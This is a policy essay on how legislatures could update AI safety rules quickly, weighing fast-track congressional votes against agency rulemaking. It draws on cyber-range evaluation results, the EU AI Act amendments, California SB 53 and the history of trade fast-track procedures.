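# Fast-track votes and commissions for updating AI safety rules

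## Why AI safety rules date quickly, and what a legislature can promise in advance

A fast-track procedure is a set of rules, written into a statute, that sets deadlines for a defined kind of proposal, limits debate on it and guarantees it a route to a vote. The US Congress has used such procedures to approve trade agreements, close military bases and cancel federal agencies' regulations. For the base closures, an independent commission drew up a list that Congress could accept or reject only as a whole. A legislature could use the same device to tighten its AI safety rules (make them stricter or extend their reach) or relax them (make them weaker, narrower or later to take effect). The reason to consider it is that AI models gain new abilities within months, while Congress often needs years to pass a law on a contested subject and frequently passes none.

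### What an AI safety rule contains

AI safety rules place legal duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. A threshold determines which companies and models a rule covers. Testing requirements make a developer check its models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. Reporting duties make it publish its safety plans or tell the government about serious incidents. Security measures protect the model from theft and tampering.

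These parts age at different rates. A duty to report serious incidents can stand for years, because the harm that makes an incident serious does not depend on how the model works. Security requirements date sooner, because adequate protection depends on what attackers can do. Thresholds and tests date fastest, because they consist of numbers and named procedures. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, set its threshold at 10^26 operations and reserved its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Both laws use training compute as a proxy for capability, which becomes less accurate as developers learn to get more out of the same amount of compute.

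### From the easiest network to the hardest in eight months

The most precisely dated evidence of how fast AI capabilities change comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government research organisation that has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. Some of its tests are cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model tries to take over. One range, "The Last Ones", is a small, weakly defended network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and the institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next best model completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview failed on another range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates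 an attack on industrial equipment.

That failure did not last. The following month, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. A rule that required testing each new model only at its release would have missed this improvement.

The UK's AI Security Institute had warned in April that cyber ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the strongest models, and it then built harder ones. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps on the hardest, "Zero Energy", and left no deliberate way in. Designing, building and hardening it took five months. On 1 December 2026, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had beaten the range in every completed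 run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, and its predecessor GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete.

The result doesn't show that the public version would get into a real, guarded company. The institute switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The error also leaves some doubt about how hard the range was in practice. But a legislator choosing a test for a statute is concerned more narrowly with whether it still separates dangerous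 models from the rest. Suppose Congress had acted at once in April and required developers to run The Last Ones and notify the government of any model that finished it. By December the strongest models were beating a much harder network every time, so regulators could no longer have used the old range to tell which of them deserved most attention.

The AI Security Institute also measures the speed of progress directly, by tracking the length of cyber tasks (in hours of human expert time) that the best models complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on beat that trend. Over the two years of a single Congress, doubling every 8 months multiplies the task length by 8, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by about 34. The institute calls its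 curve an imperfect model and not a forecast, and it rests on few models and few long tasks, though METR, a research non-profit, found a similar pace for software engineering. AI may also be improving faster at hacking than at other abilities that a safety rule would cover. Still, a drafter who relied on the best official estimate in November would have been far off by February.

### Congress in 2026

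The US Congress normally handles bills under regular order, which sets no deadlines. A committee studies the bill and may never send it to the full chamber. If it does, the chamber's leaders largely control whether the bill reaches the floor, where members can propose amendments. The House and Senate must pass identical text. Senators can also filibuster, which means holding off a vote by refusing to end debate, and ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the 100 votes. The president can veto a bill that passes both chambers, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each.

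Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in both chambers by mid-September, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes the main safety proposals. Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced AI and assess risks such as loss of control. A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, also from opposite parties, would have required a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. The broadest proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would have made large developers publish safety frameworks.

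September looked like a favourable moment for all of them. Current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had just warned publicly about existential risks from their own products, and AI agents had been breaking into outside systems. Hawley and Blumenthal cited those break-ins in a letter pressing the leadership for a vote (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson answered that the companies could regulate themselves, and President Trump called the danger a "hoax". Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the coming recess until safeguards passed (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). The House instead left early, with no plans to return before the November elections (McDaniel, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*, 18 September 2026).

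The Senate got no further. Senator John Kennedy planned to seek unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, for a separate kill-switch bill that would leave the switch with the companies. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the elections and probably in the weeks after them. By the end of the month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) identified only one measure with a plausible chance of passing before the elections, a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that talks on a bipartisan safety bill had stalled so badly that its sponsors might not introduce it in time.

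Procedure does not fully explain this failure. The Speaker and the president opposed mandatory rules on the merits, and a timetable would not have changed their minds. But regular order meant that leaders never had to schedule a vote and no member had to go on record against testing or kill switches. A guaranteed vote would have put members on record, though the bills might well have lost. The episode is also limited as evidence about procedures for updating rules, because Congress was failing to pass a first law and such procedures can't help until there are rules to update.

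That may change in 2027. Democrats take control of both the House and the Senate in January, having won them on 3 November (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). They are planning bills on independent testing of advanced models, clearer liability when AI systems cause harm, and protection for consumers from the electricity costs of data centres, according to a Reuters story on AsiaOne, *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects a bill with mandatory testing to pass within the first few months of 2027.

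On Hashim's provisional count the morning after the election, Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. They would still need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a bill after such a defeat. The Reuters story puts the odds of that lower, but it mentions two other routes: a crisis that builds support across parties, or attaching AI provisions to one of the routine bills that Congress must pass every year. By any of these routes, a first statute would be the product of an unusual moment, and legislators could not count on another when the thresholds and tests needed revision.

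### Deciding the procedure now and the content later

The usual way to avoid going back to Congress for each revision is to delegate the rulemaking. A delegated rule is a binding rule that an agency or the executive makes under power granted by statute. For example, Congress might require developers to test their models for dangerous hacking abilities, and let an agency choose the tests and replace them when they become outdated.

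Fast track leaves the decision with elected members but changes the rules for making it. The statute typically requires a committee to release the proposal by a set date and limits the hours of debate. The debate limit prevents a filibuster, so a simple majority is enough in the Senate. Members then take an up-or-down vote, a yes-or-no vote on the whole proposal with no amendments, so opponents cannot load it with changes until its supporters abandon it. The president can still veto the proposal, because the veto power comes from the Constitution and a statute cannot remove it.

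Much also depends on the default, meaning what happens if the legislature does nothing before the deadline. Suppose an expert body proposes a stricter test in March and Congress has until June to act. The law could let the test take effect in June unless Congress blocks it, or let the proposal lapse unless Congress approves it. A divided or distracted Congress, which is the kind to plan for on the evidence of 2026, would produce a stricter rule in the first case and no change in the second.

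Under the proposal, Congress's first AI safety statute would set initial thresholds and tests and promise votes on revisions by set dates. An expert commission could write the revisions. Such a promise is a precommitment, a decision that limits one's own later choices. It is attractive partly because people who disagree about what the rules should be in 2029 might still agree today on how to settle the matter, since neither side knows which rules the evidence will support by then. However, members would have to vote on technical proposals that they had little time to study and no power to amend.

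### Whether the law should chase the technology at all

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) rejects the assumption behind the discussion so far, that AI needs rules of its own. Dickinson, a law professor, argues that new technologies from the printing press to the chatbot have set off the same cycle of wonder, fear and legislation, and that the resulting statutes tend to be brittle. On this view, general law already covers most of the harm. People injured by a product can sue, and fraud is illegal whether or not the culprit used a language model. Courts adapt these principles case by case, so no one has to predict where the technology is heading. A legislature that struggles to keep its AI rules current would, by this argument, have created the problem by writing AI-specific rules.

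Dickinson also argues that tailored rules can have worse problems than becoming outdated. Legislators and agencies lack the detailed, changing knowledge that good technical rules require, so they get it from the largest companies, which then shape the rules to suit themselves and burden smaller rivals. Agencies also find it hard to correct mistakes, because rulemaking has accumulated so many procedural steps that they avoid reopening old rules, a problem administrative lawyers call ossification.

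These points have different implications for a faster vote. If the trouble with tailored rules is that nobody can revise them, a guaranteed vote on revisions addresses that directly, and Dickinson's account of ossification supports fast track. If the trouble is ignorance or industry influence, voting faster could make it worse. The record of the cyber tests gives some support to the worry about ignorance. The specialists who built Zero Energy spent five months on it and misjudged how long it would last.

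But general law gives developers little guidance before anyone gets hurt, which is when safety rules are most useful. A court can decide after a disaster whether a developer took reasonable care, but it rarely tells the developer beforehand which tests to run. Congress could enact a broad duty to "test adequately for dangerous capabilities", and the wording would never go out of date, but somebody would still have to decide what was adequate this year. If the law named no test, the company would decide at first and a judge later, so the standard would still be updated, but out of public view and after the event. Thresholds raise the same difficulty. The phrase "powerful models" won't date, but it leaves a developer guessing whether the law applies, while a figure such as 10^26 operations gives a clear answer that becomes a little less sensible each year.

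Dickinson's argument is more useful as a guide to drafting than as a reason to abandon fast-track updates. A legislature can write the duties to report incidents, keep models secure and not deceive regulators in general terms and leave them unchanged. The fast-track procedure would then mainly cover thresholds and required tests. This narrow scope also suits an up-or-down vote, because members who cannot amend a proposal are more likely to understand one that changes two numbers and a test than one that rewrites the whole law.

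## Leaving updates to an agency instead of a vote

Thresholds and required tests are also the parts of a law that legislatures most often hand to an agency. For example, Congress passed statutes telling the Environmental Protection Agency to set and revisit limits on ozone in the air and arsenic in drinking water, rather than voting on those limits itself. Anyone who proposes a fast-track vote for AI safety rules has to show that it would improve on having an agency write them.

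### The ordinary way to change a US rule

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the usual steps. An agency publishes a proposed rule with its reasons and invites public comments, typically for 30 to 60 days. It then answers the significant comments, revises the text where it agrees with them, and publishes a final rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 days later. The White House reviews important rules before each publication and can take 90 days each time, or longer with an extension. Two full 90-day reviews, a 60-day comment period and the 30-day wait add up to nine months, not counting the time spent drafting the rule and answering comments. At the pace the AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, the length of hacking task the best models can complete would nearly quadruple in that time.

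Agencies take years to finish many rules. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 16 rules and found that they had taken about four years on average. In 2012 it reported that federal workplace safety standards had taken more than seven years on average, and one had taken 19. Those standards needed extensive scientific evidence and faced determined opponents, so a change to a compute threshold should be quicker. But frontier developers can afford good lawyers, and an agency that expects a lawsuit spends longer preparing its case. A company can challenge the final rule in federal court, where judges can suspend it while they consider the case and strike it down if the agency exceeded its powers or failed to explain its reasoning.

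### Three days from filing to force

An agency can avoid the wait by issuing an interim final rule, which takes effect first and collects comments afterwards. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, did this in November 2026. For years it had restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but they could still rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. Its new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send such chips to any data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The bureau had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), and the new rule sharply narrows that position.

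The bureau filed the rule on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November. Comments stay open until 19 January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, so the bureau has about four weeks after comments close to correct any mistakes before that deadline. It might need to correct the amount of computing power that triggers the licence requirement, which Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on.

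Congress is unlikely to vote on an update within three days. Most agencies couldn't act that fast either. The bureau could because the 2018 export control statute exempts it from the usual duty to take comments first and from most court review. Without such an exemption, an agency that wants to skip comments must show "good cause", meaning that waiting would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest, and judges read those words narrowly. Congress could write an exemption into an AI safety statute, but companies would then lose their chance to point out mistakes before a rule binds them.

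The chip rule doesn't strongly support the common defence of delegation, that agencies have expertise. The bureau's own press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

Speed also made an earlier rule easy to abandon. In its last days, the Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), another interim final rule. It would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and controlled exports of some advanced models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework, but took another 18 months to rescind it formally, in the same document that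 created the remote access rule. In the meantime, as Morrison Foerster notes, companies could not be sure which parts of the framework remained valid.

### Less deference from the courts

For 40 years, when a statute was ambiguous, federal judges accepted an agency's interpretation if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves which reading is best. Suppose a statute required companies to test frontier models before "release", and an agency later interpreted that word to include internal use. Before the ruling, a developer challenging the agency would have had to show that this reading was unreasonable, but now it only has to persuade a judge that another reading is better.

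The major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), is a further obstacle. It requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress for a decision of great economic and political significance. If a statute mentioned only testing and reporting, an agency that used it to make developers get a licence before releasing a model would probably lose in court.

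The executive may be tempted to stretch its powers when no existing law fits the danger. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the government used export controls on 12 June 2026 to forbid Anthropic to give foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, objects that officials improvised with powers designed for other purposes and gave Anthropic no due process, but takes no side on whether the danger justified the order.

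A fast-track vote avoids these legal problems because the measure Congress passes is itself a statute. Developers could not argue that Congress had never authorised the change or had failed to answer their comments, though they could still argue that it violated the Constitution, for instance by compelling speech.

This advantage matters less for thresholds than for new duties. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court accepted that Congress can expressly give an agency discretion. Judges then check that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. A provision such as "the Secretary may by rule raise or lower the compute threshold" would give an agency fairly secure legal authority to make that change. The case for a vote is stronger when an update would create an obligation that the original statute did not provide for.

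### What the European Commission can change by itself

The European Union's AI Act includes this kind of express permission. Most of the Act can change only through new legislation, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can amend certain provisions by adopting a "delegated act". Article 7 lets it change the list of high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. Article 51(3) requires it to amend the threshold of 10^25 operations for general-purpose models when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware.

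To add a use to the high-risk list, the Commission must find that it falls within one of the areas the Act already covers and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. To remove one, it must find that the use no longer poses a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection in EU law. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, point out that it is unclear what information would lead the EU to add or remove a use. They don't think this is necessarily a defect, because rules that try to anticipate every contingency tend to fail.

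After the Commission adopts a delegated act, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, restates these terms. Under the amended Act, the Commission's main powers still run for five years from August 2024 and renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal. Either institution can still revoke them at any time.

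Congress could not copy this arrangement exactly. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one chamber alone cannot cancel an executive decision. To block an agency's rule, both chambers must pass a measure and send it to the president, as they do under the Congressional Review Act.

### The Digital Omnibus

The first formal amendments to the AI Act came through full legislation, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). That implies that two years after the Act became law, the Commission had not yet used its quicker power to amend the threshold or the high-risk list. The most urgent problem was that the main duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, before the technical standards for compliance and many of the national enforcement authorities were ready. The quicker power could not fix this, because the Commission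 cannot amend the Act's starting dates alone.

| Provision | AI Act as adopted in 2024 | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must take measures to ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take measures to support its development |
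| AI in machinery | Mainly under the AI Act | Mainly under the EU's machinery rules |
| Systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |

The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which affects how many products count as high-risk. It gave the Commission a delegated power to limit some duties where other product laws offer equivalent protection.

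All this went through the ordinary legislative procedure, in which Parliament and the Council must agree on the same text. The original proposal, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), is dated 19 November 2025. The European Parliament (2026) adopted amendments on 26 March, its negotiators reached a deal with the Council on 7 May, and it adopted its final position on 16 June. The Council approved the text on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, 250 days after the proposal and six days before the deadline.

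Parliament passed the simplification of the AI Act by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Greens and The Left argued that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" and had no need to reopen the Act, though they welcomed the ban on "nudification" apps. The centrist Renew group and several groups on the right complained that the simplification did not go far enough. In PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, Parliament defends the postponement as a way to prevent legal uncertainty while keeping the Act's main provisions.

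According to its preamble, the Omnibus aims to ease compliance "without reducing the level of protection". That is hard to reconcile with a 16-month delay, during which a hiring system can operate without the safeguards the Act had promised. Defenders of the delay are right that companies would have struggled to comply with duties whose technical content did not yet exist. But the missing standards also show a risk of delegation. The EU had left the technical detail to standards bodies, which work slowly and, according to *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025), draw most of their participants from large multinational companies. When those bodies fell behind, legislators had to step in.

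Kolt and colleagues had predicted that the Act would be difficult to amend, yet the EU amended it in about eight months without any special procedure. The deadline probably helped. If legislators had done nothing, the duties would have started in August, so everyone who wanted relief was working towards the same date. Legislators who want to tighten a rule seldom have such a deadline. The ban on sexual deepfakes did pass, after a scandal over images made with the chatbot Grok, but as part of a package whose main purpose was to relax the Act.

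### Updating clauses in California and Congress

Under California's SB 53, an agency recommends updates and legislators decide whether to make them. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Those definitions contain the law's thresholds for computing power and revenue. The department must consider, among other things, whether a company could tell before training a model that the law would apply to it. The department sends its report to the legislature, which doesn't have to vote on it. The first report is due within weeks, so nobody yet knows whether legislators will act on the recommendations.

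In Congress, the most detailed proposal came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, who published a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft's main duties applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The draft would let the Commerce Department regulate the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of the safety documents that companies must publish. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, would license auditors and set minimum requirements for audits.

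Bullock considers these powers the best part of the draft and contrasts it with state laws that lack them. Illinois requires audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but no agency has explicit authority to define those standards for AI. In California, xAI complied with SB 53 by publishing a cursory safety framework, and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. A federal agency with rulemaking power could raise the minimum requirements whenever companies found a way to meet them only on paper.

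The draft also contained a sunset clause for preemption, the draft's bar on state laws that specifically regulate AI development. The bar would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it, which would have given supporters of a single national standard a reason to come back and negotiate.

Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, with different thresholds. Any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have some duties regardless of its revenue, because the earlier version would have exempted a rich laboratory that had nothing to sell yet. The heavier duties depended on spending as well as revenue. The deadline for reporting serious incidents fell from 15 days to 72 hours. Two legislators who had worked on the subject for months revised their own thresholds within seven weeks, so the first version Congress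 enacts will probably need revision too.

The FRONTIER Act lets an agency raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Increases may well be necessary, because models that are no longer near the frontier will pass 10^26 operations as computing gets cheaper. But a threshold that can only rise would miss dangerous models trained with less compute, and lowering it would take a new act of Congress under regular order.

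The bill sets tighter limits on emergency powers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, first for 45 days and then for 90, and could renew the order only with a new finding. However, the narrower preemption in the new bill appears to have no end date.

### Where an agency does better than a vote

If companies or outside researchers show that a proposed test is easy to cheat, an agency can replace the test before it publishes the final rule, but members of Congress facing an up-or-down vote could not. An agency must explain its choice, and a court can strike down a poorly reasoned rule, whereas Congress can enact a badly chosen number without giving any reasons. Agency staff also work on the subject between updates. Bullock argues that the government cannot build this kind of competence in days or even months, so it needs to start before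 a crisis.

But an agency's rules can change with the administration, as the chip rules did in 2025, and Congress has few ways to prevent that. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ended removal protections for agency officials, which had been the usual way to keep regulators independent of the president. The FRONTIER Act did not include such protections. It put an official without a fixed term in charge and provided no money. If Congress changed a threshold by a vote, a new president could not undo the change without another statute.

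An agency may also decline to act. Bullock doubted in July that the Commerce Department would prioritise AI safety, given Secretary Howard Lutnick's apparent scepticism. Congress can set a deadline for a new rule, and a court can enforce it, but judges will generally order the agency to decide without dictating the outcome. A reluctant agency can comply by keeping the current threshold. A scheduled vote would avoid this problem only if somebody outside the agency could write the proposal.

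## Setting up a fast-track vote: the timetable, the default and the vote count

Committees and leaders in Congress can normally stop a bill by ignoring it, so the statute has to keep them from doing this to an update, whoever writes it. Congress has enacted dozens of procedures for this, and some work much better than others. *Expedited or "Fast-Track" Legislative Procedures* (2015), a briefing by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, lists eight elements that a procedure can include: a definition of the measure, mandatory introduction, a committee deadline, a way to take the measure from a committee that misses the deadline, privileged access to the floor, a limit on debate, a ban on amendments, and a link between the House and Senate versions. A procedure that lacks any one of them leaves room for delay.

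### Getting the proposal to the floor

Suppose an AI safety statute required the Commerce Department to send Congress revised thresholds and tests every March. It would need to define which measures qualify for the fast track. The Congressional Research Service's *Expedited Procedures in the House* (2015) compares 54 procedures, about half of which specify the exact text of the measure, with blanks to fill in. Looser definitions lead to disputes. For example, one fisheries law covers any resolution "the effect of which is to prohibit" certain international agreements, which might include a resolution that makes an agreement impractical without banning it. If the AI statute covered any "measure to update AI safety requirements", members would be tempted to add a liability shield or a bar on state laws, which could then pass the Senate with 51 votes instead of 60.

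Requiring someone to introduce the bill matters less. The Trade Act of 1974 makes the party leaders in each chamber introduce the president's trade bills, "by request" if they would rather not endorse them. Most procedures rely on a member to volunteer. Somebody usually does, but a late volunteer wastes days if the deadline is already running.

Committees are a bigger obstacle, because they kill most bills by not acting on them, and a deadline alone does not prevent this. The War Powers Act of 1973 requires committees to report certain measures by a set date but has no procedure for when they don't. Under the Trade Act, a committee automatically loses control of a trade bill after 45 days on which its chamber is in session. Other procedures let members vote to take a measure away from the committee. But more than a quarter of the House procedures have neither mechanism, so a committee can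 still block a measure by not acting on it.

Some of these gaps are probably deliberate. The Congressional Research Service's *“Fast-Track” or Expedited Procedures* describes two trade bills from the late 1990s that gave trade agreements full fast-track protection. They also offered a fast track to resolutions on whether an agreement qualified for that protection, but only if the committees chose to release them, so the committees kept control of the resolutions while appearing to speed them up. Anyone judging an AI bill that promises "expedited procedures" should check what happens if the committee ignores the proposal.

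A measure that leaves committee can still wait indefinitely for floor time. Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, a stalled resolution leaves the House committee automatically, but the Speaker then decides whether anyone may call it up. In the Senate, opponents can filibuster the motion to take up a bill before debate on the bill begins. Effective procedures make that motion privileged, which lets it interrupt other business, and bar debate on it. Members can still vote against taking up the measure, but they do so in public. In September 2026, members of Congress avoided such a vote on AI testing and kill switches.

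Even the trade procedure's deadline has a gap. The procedure calls for a final vote within 15 days of session after a bill leaves committee. But Beth (2016), in *Implementing Bills for Trade Agreements*, points out that the statute doesn't specify what happens if nobody moves to take up the bill, or if the chamber keeps voting that motion down. A drafter could require the chamber to vote on the measure itself on the last day.

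### Debate, amendments and a single text

The House already limits debate on almost everything, so the fast-track limit matters mainly in the Senate, where it prevents a filibuster. The Trade Act allows 20 hours of debate, which takes roughly 30 hours because votes and other interruptions don't count toward the limit.

Members give up more under the ban on amendments, but the timetable depends on it. If the House raised a compute threshold to 10^27 operations and the Senate kept it at 10^26, they would have to negotiate a common text. Beth notes that Congress has never found an effective way to make the two chambers agree by a fixed date. An amended bill might also no longer meet the statute's definition and so lose its fast-track protection.

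Even if the two chambers pass identical texts, nothing can go to the president until both have passed the same bill. The procedure therefore has the second chamber take its final vote on the bill it received from the first. Bills that raise revenue must start in the House, which can add time, so a drafter should keep taxes out of AI updates.

The Trade Act's limits add up to at most 90 days of session, which take about half a year. AI updates would need shorter limits. They would also need a rule for proposals still pending when a two-year Congress ends, because all unfinished bills expire then and the Trade Act does not revive them.

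### What Congress got for giving up amendments

Trade agreements show how a procedure with all eight elements performs over decades. From 1934, Congress let presidents negotiate tariff cuts and put them into effect by proclamation, within limits. By the 1970s, negotiators were spending more of their time on other barriers, such as health standards and customs procedures. Removing those often meant changing US law, and Congress would not let the president do that alone. Under the Trade Act of 1974, the president could instead submit a bill to carry out an agreement, and Congress would vote on it by a deadline, without amendments. Supporters of this arrangement, now called trade promotion authority, argue that foreign governments would hesitate to make concessions if Congress could rewrite the deal afterwards.

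In return, Congress gets influence earlier in the process. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA)* (2022) explains that only agreements that "make progress" towards negotiating objectives in the statute qualify for the fast track. The president must also notify and consult Congress before, during and after the negotiations. If Congress considers the consultation inadequate, it can withdraw the fast track.

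The two committees responsible for tax and trade usually hold a "mock markup", a rehearsal in which members debate and amend a draft before the president formally submits it. The president doesn't have to accept their changes, but Beth notes that ignoring the committees is risky because they control the main ways of withdrawing the fast track. In 2008 President George W. Bush submitted an agreement with Colombia without a mock markup, and the House suspended the timetable.

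The mock markup is a custom rather than a legal requirement, and Congress skipped it for a major recent agreement, the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). Negotiators substantially revised the USMCA after its text first became public, and according to the Congressional Research Service, Congress did not receive the new text before the bill was introduced. An AI statute that relies on early consultation to make up for banning amendments should therefore require the consultation and set a minimum time for it.

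Since 1979 Congress has approved 17 trade agreements, all but one of them under fast track, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Votes on Free Trade Agreements and Trade Promotion Authority* (2024). The margins varied widely:

| Agreement | House vote | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|
| Israel, 1985 | 422–0 | Voice vote |
| Canada, 1988 | 366–40 | 83–9 |
| NAFTA, 1993 | 234–200 | 61–38 |
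| World Trade Organization agreements, 1994 | 288–146 | 76–24 |
| Central America and the Dominican Republic, 2005 | 217–215 | 55–45 |
| Oman, 2006 | 221–205 | 62–32 |
| Colombia, 2011 | 262–167 | 66–33 |
| South Korea, 2011 | 278–151 | 83–15 |
| USMCA, 2019–20 | 385–41 | 89–10 |

Of the agreements that went to a recorded Senate vote, only the Central American one got fewer than 60 votes. Judging by final votes alone, avoiding the filibuster changed the outcome once in four decades. That probably understates how much it mattered, because some senators who voted yes might have joined a filibuster earlier to extract changes.

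Congress has eventually approved every agreement that a president submitted under the procedure, but presidents choose what to submit. The United States signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement with 11 other countries, in 2016, and Congress never voted on it. This record is therefore weak evidence of whether Congress would approve an unpopular proposal if the statute required a vote on it.

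The timetable also covers only the last stage, because the statute sets no deadline for submitting an agreement to Congress. The United States signed the Colombia agreement in November 2006, and Congress approved it in October 2011, nine days after President Obama submitted a new bill. An AI statute would need a deadline for submitting the proposal as well as for the vote, or a reluctant official could prevent a vote by not submitting a proposal.

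Congress has often argued more fiercely over the procedure than over the agreements. The House rejected a renewal of the authority by 243 votes to 180 in 1998, then approved renewals by 215 to 212 in 2002 and 218 to 208 in 2015. Each grant runs for a limited period, and the authority was out of force for about two-thirds of the time between 1994 and late 2024. It last expired on 1 July 2021. The Biden administration did not ask for a new grant, at least in its first two years, and pursued narrower deals that it could make without changing US law. House Republicans have introduced a bill to renew the 2015 law, according to the law firm White & Case.

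A fast track for AI updates could lapse in the same way if the law gave it an end date. The trade version has survived partly on the argument that foreign governments are waiting for Congress to honour its side of a bargain, which would apply to AI updates only if countries had negotiated the thresholds jointly. Otherwise, supporters would have to defend the ban on amendments as a way to get an answer on time, which is a weaker reason for members to give up their power to change the text.

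### If Congress does nothing

A trade agreement that requires changes to US law cannot take full effect if Congress does nothing. The alternative is to let a proposal take effect unless Congress objects. Congress once had an easy way to object, the legislative veto, which often let a single chamber cancel an executive decision. Between 1932 and 1975, Congress wrote 295 congressional veto provisions into 196 statutes.

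The U.S. Supreme Court ended the practice in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983. The Attorney General had allowed Chadha to stay in the United States, and the House had voted to overrule that decision and have him deported. The Court held that the House had exercised legislative power, because its vote changed the legal rights of people outside Congress. The Constitution allows Congress to do that only if both chambers pass a measure and present it to the president.

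After *Chadha*, Congress can still stop a change by passing a resolution of disapproval, but the president can veto it. Suppose the Commerce Department changes an AI safety rule with the president's support. If all members vote, 34 senators or 146 representatives, just over a third of either chamber, can block an override and preserve the change.

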